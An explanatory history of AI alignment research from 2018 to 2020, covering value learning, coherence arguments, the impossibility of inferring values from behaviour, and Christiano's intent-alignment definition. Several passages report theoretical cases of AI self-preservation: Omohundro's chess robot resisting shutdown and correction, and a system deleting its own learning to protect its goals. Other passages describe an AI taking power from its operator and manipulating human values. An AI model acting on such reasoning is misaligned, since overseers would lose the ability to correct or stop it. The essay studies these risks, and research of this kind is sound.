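# From value learning to intent alignment and scalable oversight, 2018 to 2020

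## What alignment researchers were trying to do before 2018

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, especially systems that may one day outperform people at most tasks. Before 2018, many alignment researchers pictured such a system as a maximiser, a machine that gives every outcome a numerical score and always takes the action it expects to score highest. On this view, the hard part was getting the scores right. Nobody knew how to write them down, so the natural plan was to have the machine learn them from people. Between 2018 and 2020, much of the field began instead to describe its task as building an AI that tries to do what its operator (the person or group it is supposed to serve) wants, and supervising that AI once its work becomes too hard for people to check.

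### Why a capable AI might maximise a utility function

Economists call this score a *utility function*. It assigns each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as large as possible on average. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the example of someone who scores an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Suppose a stranger offers to trade this person's apple for a coin flip that pays an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so an agent maximising expected utility would trade. It would make the same choices if every number were doubled.

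"Value" in this literature mostly has the same technical sense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, complains in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that readers take the word to mean moral principles, when he means roughly utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, including a pizza.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued at a conference in March 2008 that a future AI of unknown design would maximise something. His argument, which he later posted in a transcript titled *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), rests on the expected utility theorem from economics. As Omohundro states it, any agent must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or other agents can drain its resources and give it nothing in return.

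Yudkowsky's example of such a drain is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps that for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. The diner is back to the original slice and a penny poorer. This cycle is possible because no set of scores fits all three preferences.

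A second example extends the argument from consistency to quantities. A hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible can buy a liver transplant for $1,000,000, which saves one child, or a dialysis machine for $100,000, which saves three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more people with less money. An administrator who avoids every such mistake will look to an observer as though he had one fixed price for a life, even if he has always refused to think of one. The match is slightly inexact because his budget is limited and he can't buy part of a transplant or machine.

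People often fall short of this standard, so Omohundro gave a further argument for why an AI would come closer. Markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the mistakes that a rival is currently exploiting. A machine that can rewrite its own software could look for all its possible mistakes and fix them in advance, as long as the repairs didn't take too many resources. In the limit, this process would produce the rational agent described in economics textbooks.

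He then worked out what this implied for a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would protect its utility function from changes, since a future version with other goals would play less chess. It would also gather computing power, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with nearly any goal. If its builders made a mistake in the utility function, the robot would resist their attempts to correct it.

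The weak point is the step from a machine that behaves as if it has a goal to one that really has a goal and pursues it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that ranks that history above all others. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that the theorems exist in the form people cite. The maximiser was nonetheless a common working model. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley, adopted it "by fiat" in *What is ambitious value learning?*, which opened his 2018 series on value learning. He noted that people usually justify the model by the utility theorem, or as an idealisation of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does.

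### Why a slightly wrong utility function looked disastrous

Alignment researchers expected small errors in a utility function to do much more damage than small errors in a bridge design, where being wrong by a few per cent usually reduces the safety margin by a few per cent. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gave the reason in a short passage that others later quoted. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and someone may care a great deal about one of those variables. Russell compared the result to King Midas getting what he asked for.

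Nate Soares of MIRI developed this point in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). He opens with a superintelligent system told to find a process that removes cancer cells from a human body without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping test subjects. The system might do these things even if it understood that its makers didn't want them. Soares compares it to people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

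Soares then discussed Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices and build an AI that produces as much recognised happiness as it can. He asked the reader to imagine every outcome as a point in a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in one small region, where the happy-looking objects are about two metres tall and are people. Hibbard's AI would maximise only the number. It could make the most objects by making them as small as possible, and the smallest objects that the recogniser would classify as happy are mechanical dolls. A programmer could add a rule that the emotions must come from real humans, then another against drugging them, but the system would still maximise the count and would move on to the nearest method that the rules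 had missed, such as directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Yudkowsky had made the general claim in his essay *Value is Fragile* that losing one dimension of human value is enough to make the future worthless. His example was a mind with almost all of human value, lacking only boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

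Soares's only real case was an evolutionary algorithm that Bird and Layzell had set to design an oscillating circuit in 2002. The algorithm turned the printed tracks on the physical board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution no designer had thought of. This supports the claim that optimisers find gaps in a specification, but it doesn't show how much value would be lost if a specification were slightly wrong. For that, the field relied on thought experiments like Yudkowsky's. Soares says he is assuming the fragility of value and leaving its defence to others.

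### Learning values instead of writing them down

If the function is too intricate to write by hand, an alternative is to have an AI learn it, as in image recognition. No programmer can write the rules for spotting a cat in a video, but a system can learn to spot cats from labelled examples. Soares proposed the same approach for values. *Value learning* means having an AI infer what humans value from data about them, usually as a utility or reward function. For example, an AI might study a family's spending and conclude that the family puts its children's schooling before holidays.

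Machine learning already had a tool that looked suited to the job, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and Pieter Abbeel and Ng applied it to learning from an expert in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their example was driving, where it is hard to say exactly how the different aims trade off. If a driver slows down on wet roads, an algorithm can use that behaviour to estimate how much speed the driver gives up for safety, and a car can then be driven according to that estimate.

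There is a large distance between learning to drive like somebody and learning what humanity wants. Paul Christiano, who later joined OpenAI, separated the two projects in an essay on the wiki Arbital, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*:

- *Ambitious value learning* aims to infer one utility function good enough for a very capable AI to maximise in every situation. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, an AI with such a function could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted.
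- *Narrow value learning* aims only at the goals people pursue in some limited domain. An AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants a bug fixed without new bugs.

In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah defines the narrow kind slightly differently, as getting the right behaviour in a domain, whether or not the system represents anyone's goals. Plain imitation therefore counts. When a reader pointed out the mismatch, Shah replied that he thought both definitions described the same thing. He also observed that nearly all existing work on inverse reinforcement learning was narrow. Much of it aimed at imitation, and an imitator at best matches the human it copies, whereas the ambitious project needed a function that an AI could pursue better than people can.

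Christiano's impression was that researchers who cared about AI safety for its own sake mostly had the ambitious version in mind, while those with practical interests mostly meant the narrow one. He thought the safety researchers had dismissed the narrow version too quickly, because people have many modest goals that an AI could learn robustly, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. An AI that served those goals well might leave the big questions to humans. But he granted that it was unclear whether anything short of the ambitious version would be enough in the end, since a clever enough machine will make plans no human would have thought of.

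Soares had meanwhile listed ways in which learning could go wrong even with good data. Suppose programmers train a system to make diamond, and label outcomes by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four others. The system then learns nuclear physics, and its model of the world now has protons, neutrons and electrons as its basic objects instead of atoms, so the model no longer contains what the labels referred to. A system may also have reason to stop its own learning. A half-trained system that rates happy-looking dolls highly may predict that more training data would lower the rating and lead it to make fewer dolls. By its present ratings, it would do best to delete the part of itself that learns. To prevent this, a system needs *corrigibility*, a disposition to keep its operators informed and able to correct it or shut it down. Soares reported that nobody had a complete proposal for building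 this into a system.

Two further terms belong more to machine learning, where researchers had already published work on both ideas in 2016 and 2017. A *reward model* learns from human judgements to predict how good a behaviour is, and its predictions serve as rewards for training another model. For example, people say which of two summaries of an article is better, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a summarising system is trained on those predictions. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that humans cannot cheaply or reliably judge unaided. For example, a reviewer might use an AI helper to pick out the suspicious lines in a program too long to read.

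### The research groups and the Alignment Forum

Four groups matter most for what followed. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on the mathematical theory of ideal agents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at UC Berkeley, studied how machines can learn and serve human preferences. OpenAI and DeepMind, both companies building advanced AI, each had a safety team that ran experiments with machine-learning systems. Christiano joined OpenAI's safety team after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and eventually ran the company's language model alignment team, according to the introduction to an interview by Filan (2021).

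Value learning was the answer to the question of what the AI should maximise, but some alignment researchers were working on other questions. Soares's paper was the last of six reports in which MIRI set out its agenda, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) records. The overview of that agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Benya Fallenstein, has one chapter on specifying values, alongside chapters on agents that reason reliably and on agents that tolerate their makers' errors.

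In 2018 these groups got a common place to publish. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site that had hosted much of the early debate, announced a beta version of an alignment forum on 10 July (reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*) and launched the finished site on 29 October. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that it would replace MIRI's older Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Only members, some 50 to 100 people, could post directly. Every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote good comments back to the forum.

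To bring newcomers in, the team had arranged three series of essays, to appear at about one post a day. The launch notice, which MIRI carried on its own site, lists them with their authors:

| Series | Author and group | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded Agency | Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, MIRI | How an agent can reason when it is a part of the world it reasons about |
| Iterated Amplification | Paul Christiano, OpenAI | How to train an AI with an overseer that AI helpers make stronger |
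| Value Learning | Rohin Shah, CHAI | Whether an AI can infer human values, and whether it needs to |

The series overlapped. *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018), a digest published a week after the launch, describes a post by Demski and Garrabrant on how an agent can hand its goals to a more capable successor. The post covers the difficulty of specifying what the successor should do and the hope that something like Christiano's amplification might help. Judging by its contents page, Shah's own series, *Value Learning*, started with the ambitious project, turned to the case for utility functions in general, and finished with the narrow project. He thought the ambitious project was difficult and probably the wrong aim.

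Much of this material was older than the forum. According to the notice, Christiano and Shah had "written and compiled" their series, and Shah told a commenter that he would be adding posts by other people. Christiano's essay on narrow value learning was a reprint. Ideas also reached the forum from the companies. In his first post, for example, Shah explained the problem partly by using a classification from DeepMind. The date of a forum post is therefore weak evidence of when a research team first met the idea in it.

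Over the next two years the field's vocabulary and the teams' research plans changed together, and it is debatable which caused which. The essays may have persuaded the teams, or the teams may have reached the same ideas through their own experiments and found shared names for them in the essays. Christiano, for one, was writing the essays while working on one of the teams.

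## The argument against inferring a complete human utility function

Shah's series *Value Learning* ran from the end of October 2018 to 3 February 2019. The first part tests the ambitious project under ideal conditions, where the AI's builders have unlimited computing power and data about people. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah allowed experiments nobody could run, such as putting a person in a simulated world with fake memories of their life so far and recording what they do. These assumptions set aside many practical problems, such as an AI acting on its estimate of human values before it has learned enough. If the project fails even with unlimited data, collecting more data can't solve the problem.

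### Behaviour alone does not fix values

Suppose a woman chooses A over B. Her choice shows that she prefers A only if she is good at choosing what she prefers. She might prefer B but be so bad at choosing that she always takes the option she likes least. Or she might have no preference and pick A out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They split a person into two parts. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. What the person does in every possible situation is their *policy*, π. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π, which is one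 equation with two unknowns. In the choice between A and B, at least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, prefers A | Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Anti-rational, prefers B | Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A |
| Indifferent, has a habit | Takes A whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | A |

Observing more of a person's choices wouldn't reveal her reward function, because at least three explanations fit any policy. An observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and treat her as rational. The observer can also flip the signs and treat her as anti-rational, or set every reward to 0 and treat her actions as habit. If the observer can freely choose the planner, meaning how she turns rewards into actions, every reward function fits every policy.

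Acting cautiously under this uncertainty doesn't protect an AI from large losses either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the value an AI loses by not following the best plan. For any plan the AI follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the AI can't rule that one out.

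Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning than this one. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which choice is best. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches a rational person in enough different environments. This one remains because nobody knows how rational the person is.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists also have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, which Shah reprinted in the series, Armstrong admits he first thought that favouring the simplest explanation might work for values too. He measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

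If a woman eats too many biscuits, a sensible friend would say that she wants to be healthy but has a weak will. If someone wrote this explanation as a program, with a full reward function and a full planner, running the planner on the reward function would generate her behaviour. A few more lines would turn that behaviour into a different explanation, that she wants to do exactly what she does. This second explanation therefore needs at most a few more lines than the sensible one. The same is true of the explanations that she is anti-rational or indifferent.

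The observer can also put a minus sign in front of both the sensible planner and the sensible reward function. This pair describes a woman who wants the opposite of health and reliably acts against her own wishes. Her behaviour is the same, and the program is only about two minus signs longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of this behavior has to include the size of the effect for each product, but an explanation in which people want whatever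 they do can leave it out. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may give different answers if a researcher changes the order of the questions.

They label this last claim a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is very complicated, so a long, sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument from minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character. In his note introducing Armstrong's post, Shah adds that the proof covers only Kolmogorov complexity. He took it as suggestive evidence about the methods machine-learning researchers use in practice to favour simple models.

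A commenter on the post thought the result proved much less than its title suggested. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. The anti-rational explanation implies that he wanted to be stabbed, so he argued that an observer could surely reject it, along with many others like it. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But he thought that many wrong ones would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that by the time the programmers had excluded them all, they would have written the right one by hand. The commenter still thought a few ordinary constraints might be enough. Armstrong wanted to see them written down, and suspected they would seem harder to specify once someone tried.

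### A wrong model of human error gives wrong values

The usual way to supply the missing assumption is to treat people as roughly rational, with some random noise. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano explained why so much depends on this choice. He imagined an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI had to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy" version of the problem and thought it was still wide open.

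An AI can use a perfect model of a person only to imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. For example, a man may spend every evening scrolling on his phone when he had planned to study. A model can predict this perfectly without showing whether he prefers scrolling or lacks self-control, and an AI helping him would act differently in each case. Christiano concludes that the model of these mistakes is "the main affair". Programmers can't train it in the normal way, because machine learning rewards accurate predictions and both explanations predict the same behaviour.

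He did think the approach works in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also did not expect brain science to solve the problem. He thought that if the brain is optimising anything, the best guess is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to maximise for them.

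Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, give examples of what goes wrong when the model is slightly wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the algorithm will infer that they enjoy resetting them.

They also ran a small simulation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A rational person in this set-up would do it on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice:

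- One assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of watching her put off the work, this model was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on day nine, the model put her whole history down to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared went back to about where it had started.
- The other allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give extra weight to costs and rewards that are close at hand. It never became confident that she didn't care.

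The second model did better because its makers had thought of the right bias beforehand. This approach is promising for procrastination, which psychologists have studied at length, but an AI running large parts of the world would need to model all the important biases correctly.

Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that it has the wrong values. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model with the right goal could score lower if it made a few small errors about how the person plans, and training would then favour the model with the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of how a person works would reveal the goal. They reply that linguists had a similar expectation about language, but models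 that predicted each word from the previous few outperformed models that treated sentences as trees.

Some of their worries are about practical limits on data, and would go away if an AI had a person's entire policy. The error model would still be a problem, which is why Shah discussed it at such length. Later research tried to measure the danger. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises work on exactly which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate.

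Shah applied the same reasoning to a suggestion from a reader, Wei Dai. Dai proposed that the AI first learn how people would like to live while they work out what they value, perhaps somewhere safe with time to think and talk. It would then learn their full values only from people living that way. Shah replied that this is also a model of error, in which people may be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He thought it was better than most such models but could still be wrong. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

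Dai had also pointed out that people who have different experiences end up with different values. Simulating many lives for one person might therefore produce many sets of values rather than a single utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today. He added that if new experiences make someone a different person with different values, the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

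Most of this material had circulated before the series, which reprinted the posts by Christiano, Armstrong, and Steinhardt and Evans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) also published their result at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They thanked Christiano, Yudkowsky, Russell and Shah in the acknowledgements, along with Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. People at OpenAI, MIRI, CHAI and DeepMind therefore probably knew the argument by the time the series ended, whether or not they had read it on the forum.

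### Armstrong's attempt to get round his own result

Armstrong and Mindermann said their result was "no reason for despair". People guess each other's preferences, and their guesses often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Someone who sees a man trip on the stairs assumes he didn't want to fall. If researchers could write down a small set of such assumptions, an AI might be able to infer the rest from data.

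Armstrong had found an impossibility result and concluded in an earlier post that inverse reinforcement learning seemed bound to fail, but he told a commenter that he wanted to make it work. On 17 June 2019 he published a plan for getting round the result, *Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*.

He discussed the plan that September on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. He said human values are changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined, so an AI can't find a finished utility function inside a person. Under his plan, the AI would look for *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons people make in their minds, such as thinking that one imagined holiday would be nicer than another. It would then combine these into a utility function by a process the researchers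 had chosen.

In the agenda, Armstrong accepts the criticism that behaviour alone isn't enough and tries to supply the missing assumptions. It is only a plan, however, and he described the work of defining those assumptions as long and complicated. According to AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he had by then been thinking for some time about how an AI should extend its concepts to unfamiliar situations, as physicists had to do with "mass" when they learned about special relativity.

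### Whether an advanced AI has to maximise anything

Many researchers thought any advanced AI would have to maximise a utility function. If so, people could influence it only by choosing that function, which made inferring a complete human utility function seem unavoidable. In the second part of the series, Shah questioned whether an advanced AI would have to be a utility maximiser.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepted the mathematics behind coherence arguments. But any behaviour maximises some utility function, so these arguments alone aren't enough to predict what an advanced AI will do.

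His example was a calculator, which would look very intelligent, at least at arithmetic, to someone who had never seen one. One could describe it as an agent whose goal is to give accurate answers. If someone hits it with a hammer and then asks it for 5 + 3, this description predicts that it will answer 8, while anyone who knows how calculators work expects no answer at all. A calculator also doesn't build armour against hammers, as a determined pursuer of accurate answers might. The description works only in ordinary conditions and because the calculator has very few possible actions. A more elaborate utility function could fit the broken calculator too, but it would only restate what the calculator does.

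Shah still thought AI could be dangerous. He thought all the traditional worries would apply to a system that maximised a simple utility function, and he expected that people might well build AI systems that pursue goals. But this would be their choice, and they could try to build something else that did the same jobs. When he summed up the series in February 2019, he argued very strongly against the coherence argument, but he told readers to take his strong claims as "impressions, not my beliefs" and guessed that many researchers would disagree.

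*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the fullest defence of such a connection. She accepts that even a creature twitching on the ground could be maximising a function that gives 1 to each twitch it actually makes and 0 to anything else. But she objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, when the important question is what is likely, because pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more common without making any behaviour impossible.

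Grace also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. Suppose an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then gets $1 off by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the assistant likes this sequence of deals. But if its actual preferences are for gym access and saving money, both it and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace expects such changes usually to make a system less wasteful and more effective at pursuing its goals, and rarely to leave it with twitching as its only goal.

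She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. She also says the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it. She agrees with Shah that a capable AI without goals is logically possible, if that is all he meant. That possibility is most of what he needed for finding other designs, but it helps much less in predicting what companies will build. On that question, Shah later moved towards his critics. He explained that when he wrote the series, he hadn't expected deep reinforcement learning to lead to general AI. He had since come to think this was more likely, and so thought powerful systems were more likely to pursue goals.

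### The designs this left open

If maximising a utility function is a design choice, researchers can consider other kinds of useful AI system. Shah listed several. An AI could learn human norms and follow them while it carries out a task, as a delivery robot might wait in a queue even though no one included queueing in its goal. People could also build many separate AI services that check one another. For example, one system could design a drug and another could look for side effects. Eric Drexler called a world of this kind Comprehensive AI Services. Narrow value learning could help build such systems by teaching each one what people want in its domain.

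None of these designs avoids the problem of human error. Each relies on information from people, and its makers have to make assumptions about how to interpret it. For example, a manager who tells an AI that a report looks fine may have missed a mistake on page 40. Shah thought researchers should ask what assumptions of this kind any proposal depends on. He also argued that an AI needs continuing feedback from people to produce good long-term outcomes, and ambitious value learning doesn't clearly provide for that. With continuing feedback, the manager can find the mistake next week and tell the AI about it. People could also train overseers to give better feedback, much as companies train the operators of complicated computer systems.

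Shah's list also included *corrigible* behaviour, which he described as an AI trying to do what people want. Such an AI doesn't need a complete account of human values before it starts, because it can ask questions and accept corrections as it goes. Christiano had already defined alignment in a similar way.

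## Alignment as trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano published his definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* on 7 April 2018, nearly seven months before Shah's series began. The post appeared again on the Alignment Forum that November. He calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His name for the task of making powerful AI meet this condition is the *alignment problem*. Christiano had adopted the word "alignment" for this problem in 2017, after an email discussion with people at MIRI.

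He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to do what her employer wants. She might still misunderstand an instruction, or book a table at a restaurant without knowing that her employer hates the food. Learning more about his tastes would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because she was already trying to help.

In Christiano's example, an AI thinks its operator, H, likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers would distinguish two readings of "trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, the AI must aim at the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, so this AI fails. On the *de dicto* reading, it only has to aim at "whatever H wants", so it passes. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, on which an AI that bought apples for some purpose of its own would fail even if H loved them.

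An aligned AI also tries to do what H wants when it decides whether to ask a question. It considers how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of the answer, and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too, for example by not asking because it mistakenly thinks H would mind the interruption.

An AI aligned in this sense still needs some model of people's mistakes, like the other designs on Shah's list. The definition treats errors about what people want as gaps in the AI's knowledge. Its supporters hope such errors will do less damage in an AI that wants to be corrected, and critics mostly challenge this hope.

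### What counts as trying, and as wanting

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". He expects it to correspond to some more exact concept, which may not become clear until researchers have made much more progress. It is unclear what "trying" means for a piece of software. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system tries to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people aren't trying to have as many children as possible. The word also fits simple systems badly. Shah's example is a program that reads handwritten digits, which is useful but isn't meaningfully trying to help anyone.

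Christiano thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic. He counts working out what the phrase means as part of the alignment problem, since nobody could otherwise build an AI that tries to do what H wants. In the comments he explained that he meant an idealised kind of wanting. If a man asks his assistant to book a flight and she books it without mentioning that the conference has been cancelled, we would ordinarily say she had made a mistake, although she did what he wanted at that moment. Wei Dai replied that most readers take "want" to mean what someone currently wants, and that Christiano should add an adjective.

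Christiano says that alignment doesn't include working out which thing is right, but this idealisation brings back part of that problem. If "what H wants" means what H would want after hearing every important consideration, somebody has to decide which considerations are important.

Christiano also distinguishes alignment in this sense from corrigibility, though Shah had described corrigible behaviour as an AI trying to do what people want. Suppose a man gives an AI an indirect definition of his long-term values, and the AI pursues them effectively. The AI would probably take power away from him in the short term so that it could expand faster and keep him safer. Christiano would call this AI aligned but not corrigible.

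He preferred to build AI systems that serve people's short-term preferences. In another essay, *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that such a system would usually be corrigible too, because most people want to know what their AI is doing and to be able to change it. He also thought small errors might correct themselves, because a mostly corrigible AI would help its operator find the ways in which it isn't corrigible, and the next version would have fewer of them. He described this as a broad "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. He had no experiment to support these predictions about how such systems would behave.

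### Motivation and competence

A comment by Shah on Christiano's post became nearly as well known as the post itself. When LessWrong users later chose the best posts of 2018, one nominated Christiano's mainly because of that comment.

Shah pointed out that researchers had usually split the problem into definition and optimisation. They first define the behaviour they want, which is the purpose of ambitious value learning, and then find a way to produce it. Christiano's definition suggests splitting it into motivation and competence. Researchers first build an AI that is trying to do what people want, and then make it good enough to succeed. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to order its medicines. Under the first approach, the programmers write a function that scores every possible order, or train a model to learn one, and the AI finds the order that scores highest. Under the second, they build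 an AI that tries to stock what the pharmacists want, and it gets better at this with practice and advice.

Shah preferred the second approach partly because people already manage it. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew the best possible behaviour for achieving his goals or could carry it out.

He also expected its failures to be milder. If a definition is slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser may produce something terrible, as in Soares's example of the mechanical dolls. Shah expected a well-meaning but incompetent AI to cause mostly small problems, such as a late delivery of bandages. If the AI's motivation is slightly wrong, Christiano's basin of attraction might correct it. Shah said that this depends a lot on what "slightly" means. He also accepted that a well-meaning AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by building a more powerful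 AI that didn't share its motives.

Shah's other reasons concerned research. The field had spent years modelling AI systems as maximisers of expected utility, and had found many negative results and few positive ones. Those models also left little room for people to talk to the AI while it worked. But they were more precise than the new approach, which was informal and almost untested. Shah expected many colleagues to object that any sufficiently intelligent system would maximise a utility function anyway, and he wrote the section on coherence arguments in his value learning series to answer them.

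In a later review of the post, Shah added a comparison with an *assistance game*, a formal model in which an AI helps a human whose reward function it does not know. For example, an AI that thinks a guest is 70 per cent likely to want tea and 30 per cent likely to want coffee has a reason to watch what she usually drinks, or to ask. The model depends on assumptions about people, such as that their reward functions never change. An AI that was simply trying to help would have the same reasons to ask, and Shah hoped that researchers could get this behaviour without the assumptions.

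### Whether a well-meaning AI could corrupt human values

Dai thought Shah's split was useful but disagreed about which problems it made urgent. He worried that a well-meaning AI could damage the values of the people it served. It might give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might invent entertainments much more addictive than video games. It might sincerely try to help them with philosophy but produce arguments that were wrong and extremely persuasive.

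Dai compared this to a known weakness of machine-learning systems. Adding noise too faint for people to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Dai saw no reason to think human judgement was free of such weaknesses. An AI that searches for the future that people would like best might, in effect, be searching for inputs that make their judgement fail. Under Christiano's definition, this AI is aligned and its mistakes count as incompetence, a label Dai thought made them sound less important.

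Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would probably see that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions were irreversible if it didn't yet know what people valued. If it turned out that only reducing suffering mattered, for example, the AI's operator might need to put all his resources into preventing the colonisation of space, and anything he used for other projects would be a permanent loss. An AI very unsure about human values will find almost every action irreversible by some standard. Armstrong and Mindermann had reached a similar conclusion with their theorem about regret. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation by other AI systems, because a well-meaning AI would have to be very competent to do this and might not have time to learn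 how.

Christiano agreed that the corruption of values was a real problem, but he thought it needed its own name and was less urgent. He roughly estimated the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 subjective years (roughly, years measured by how much thinking gets done) at more than a third. If it came, he guessed that failures of alignment would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value, which works out at an expected loss of about 0.3 per cent a year. He guessed that work on the corruption of values would be about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai put both risks above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived in that time. He also counted about 20 people working full time on motivation and none, as far as he knew, on corruption.

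Both sides were guessing, but their guesses led to similar advice. Dai said that even if his problem was ten times smaller, it should have at least two researchers. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one. He admitted that it is bad to use a definition to lower the priority of some research, and regretted writing that a broader definition would include "much less urgent" problems, though he later decided that the wording basically reflected his view.

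By 2021 Christiano was describing Dai's problem in similar terms. He told Filan that, among the risks of early AI other than misalignment, he was most scared that people's thinking about what they want might go wrong. A society that takes a bad path may end up happy with where it is, and nobody outside can tell it to try again.

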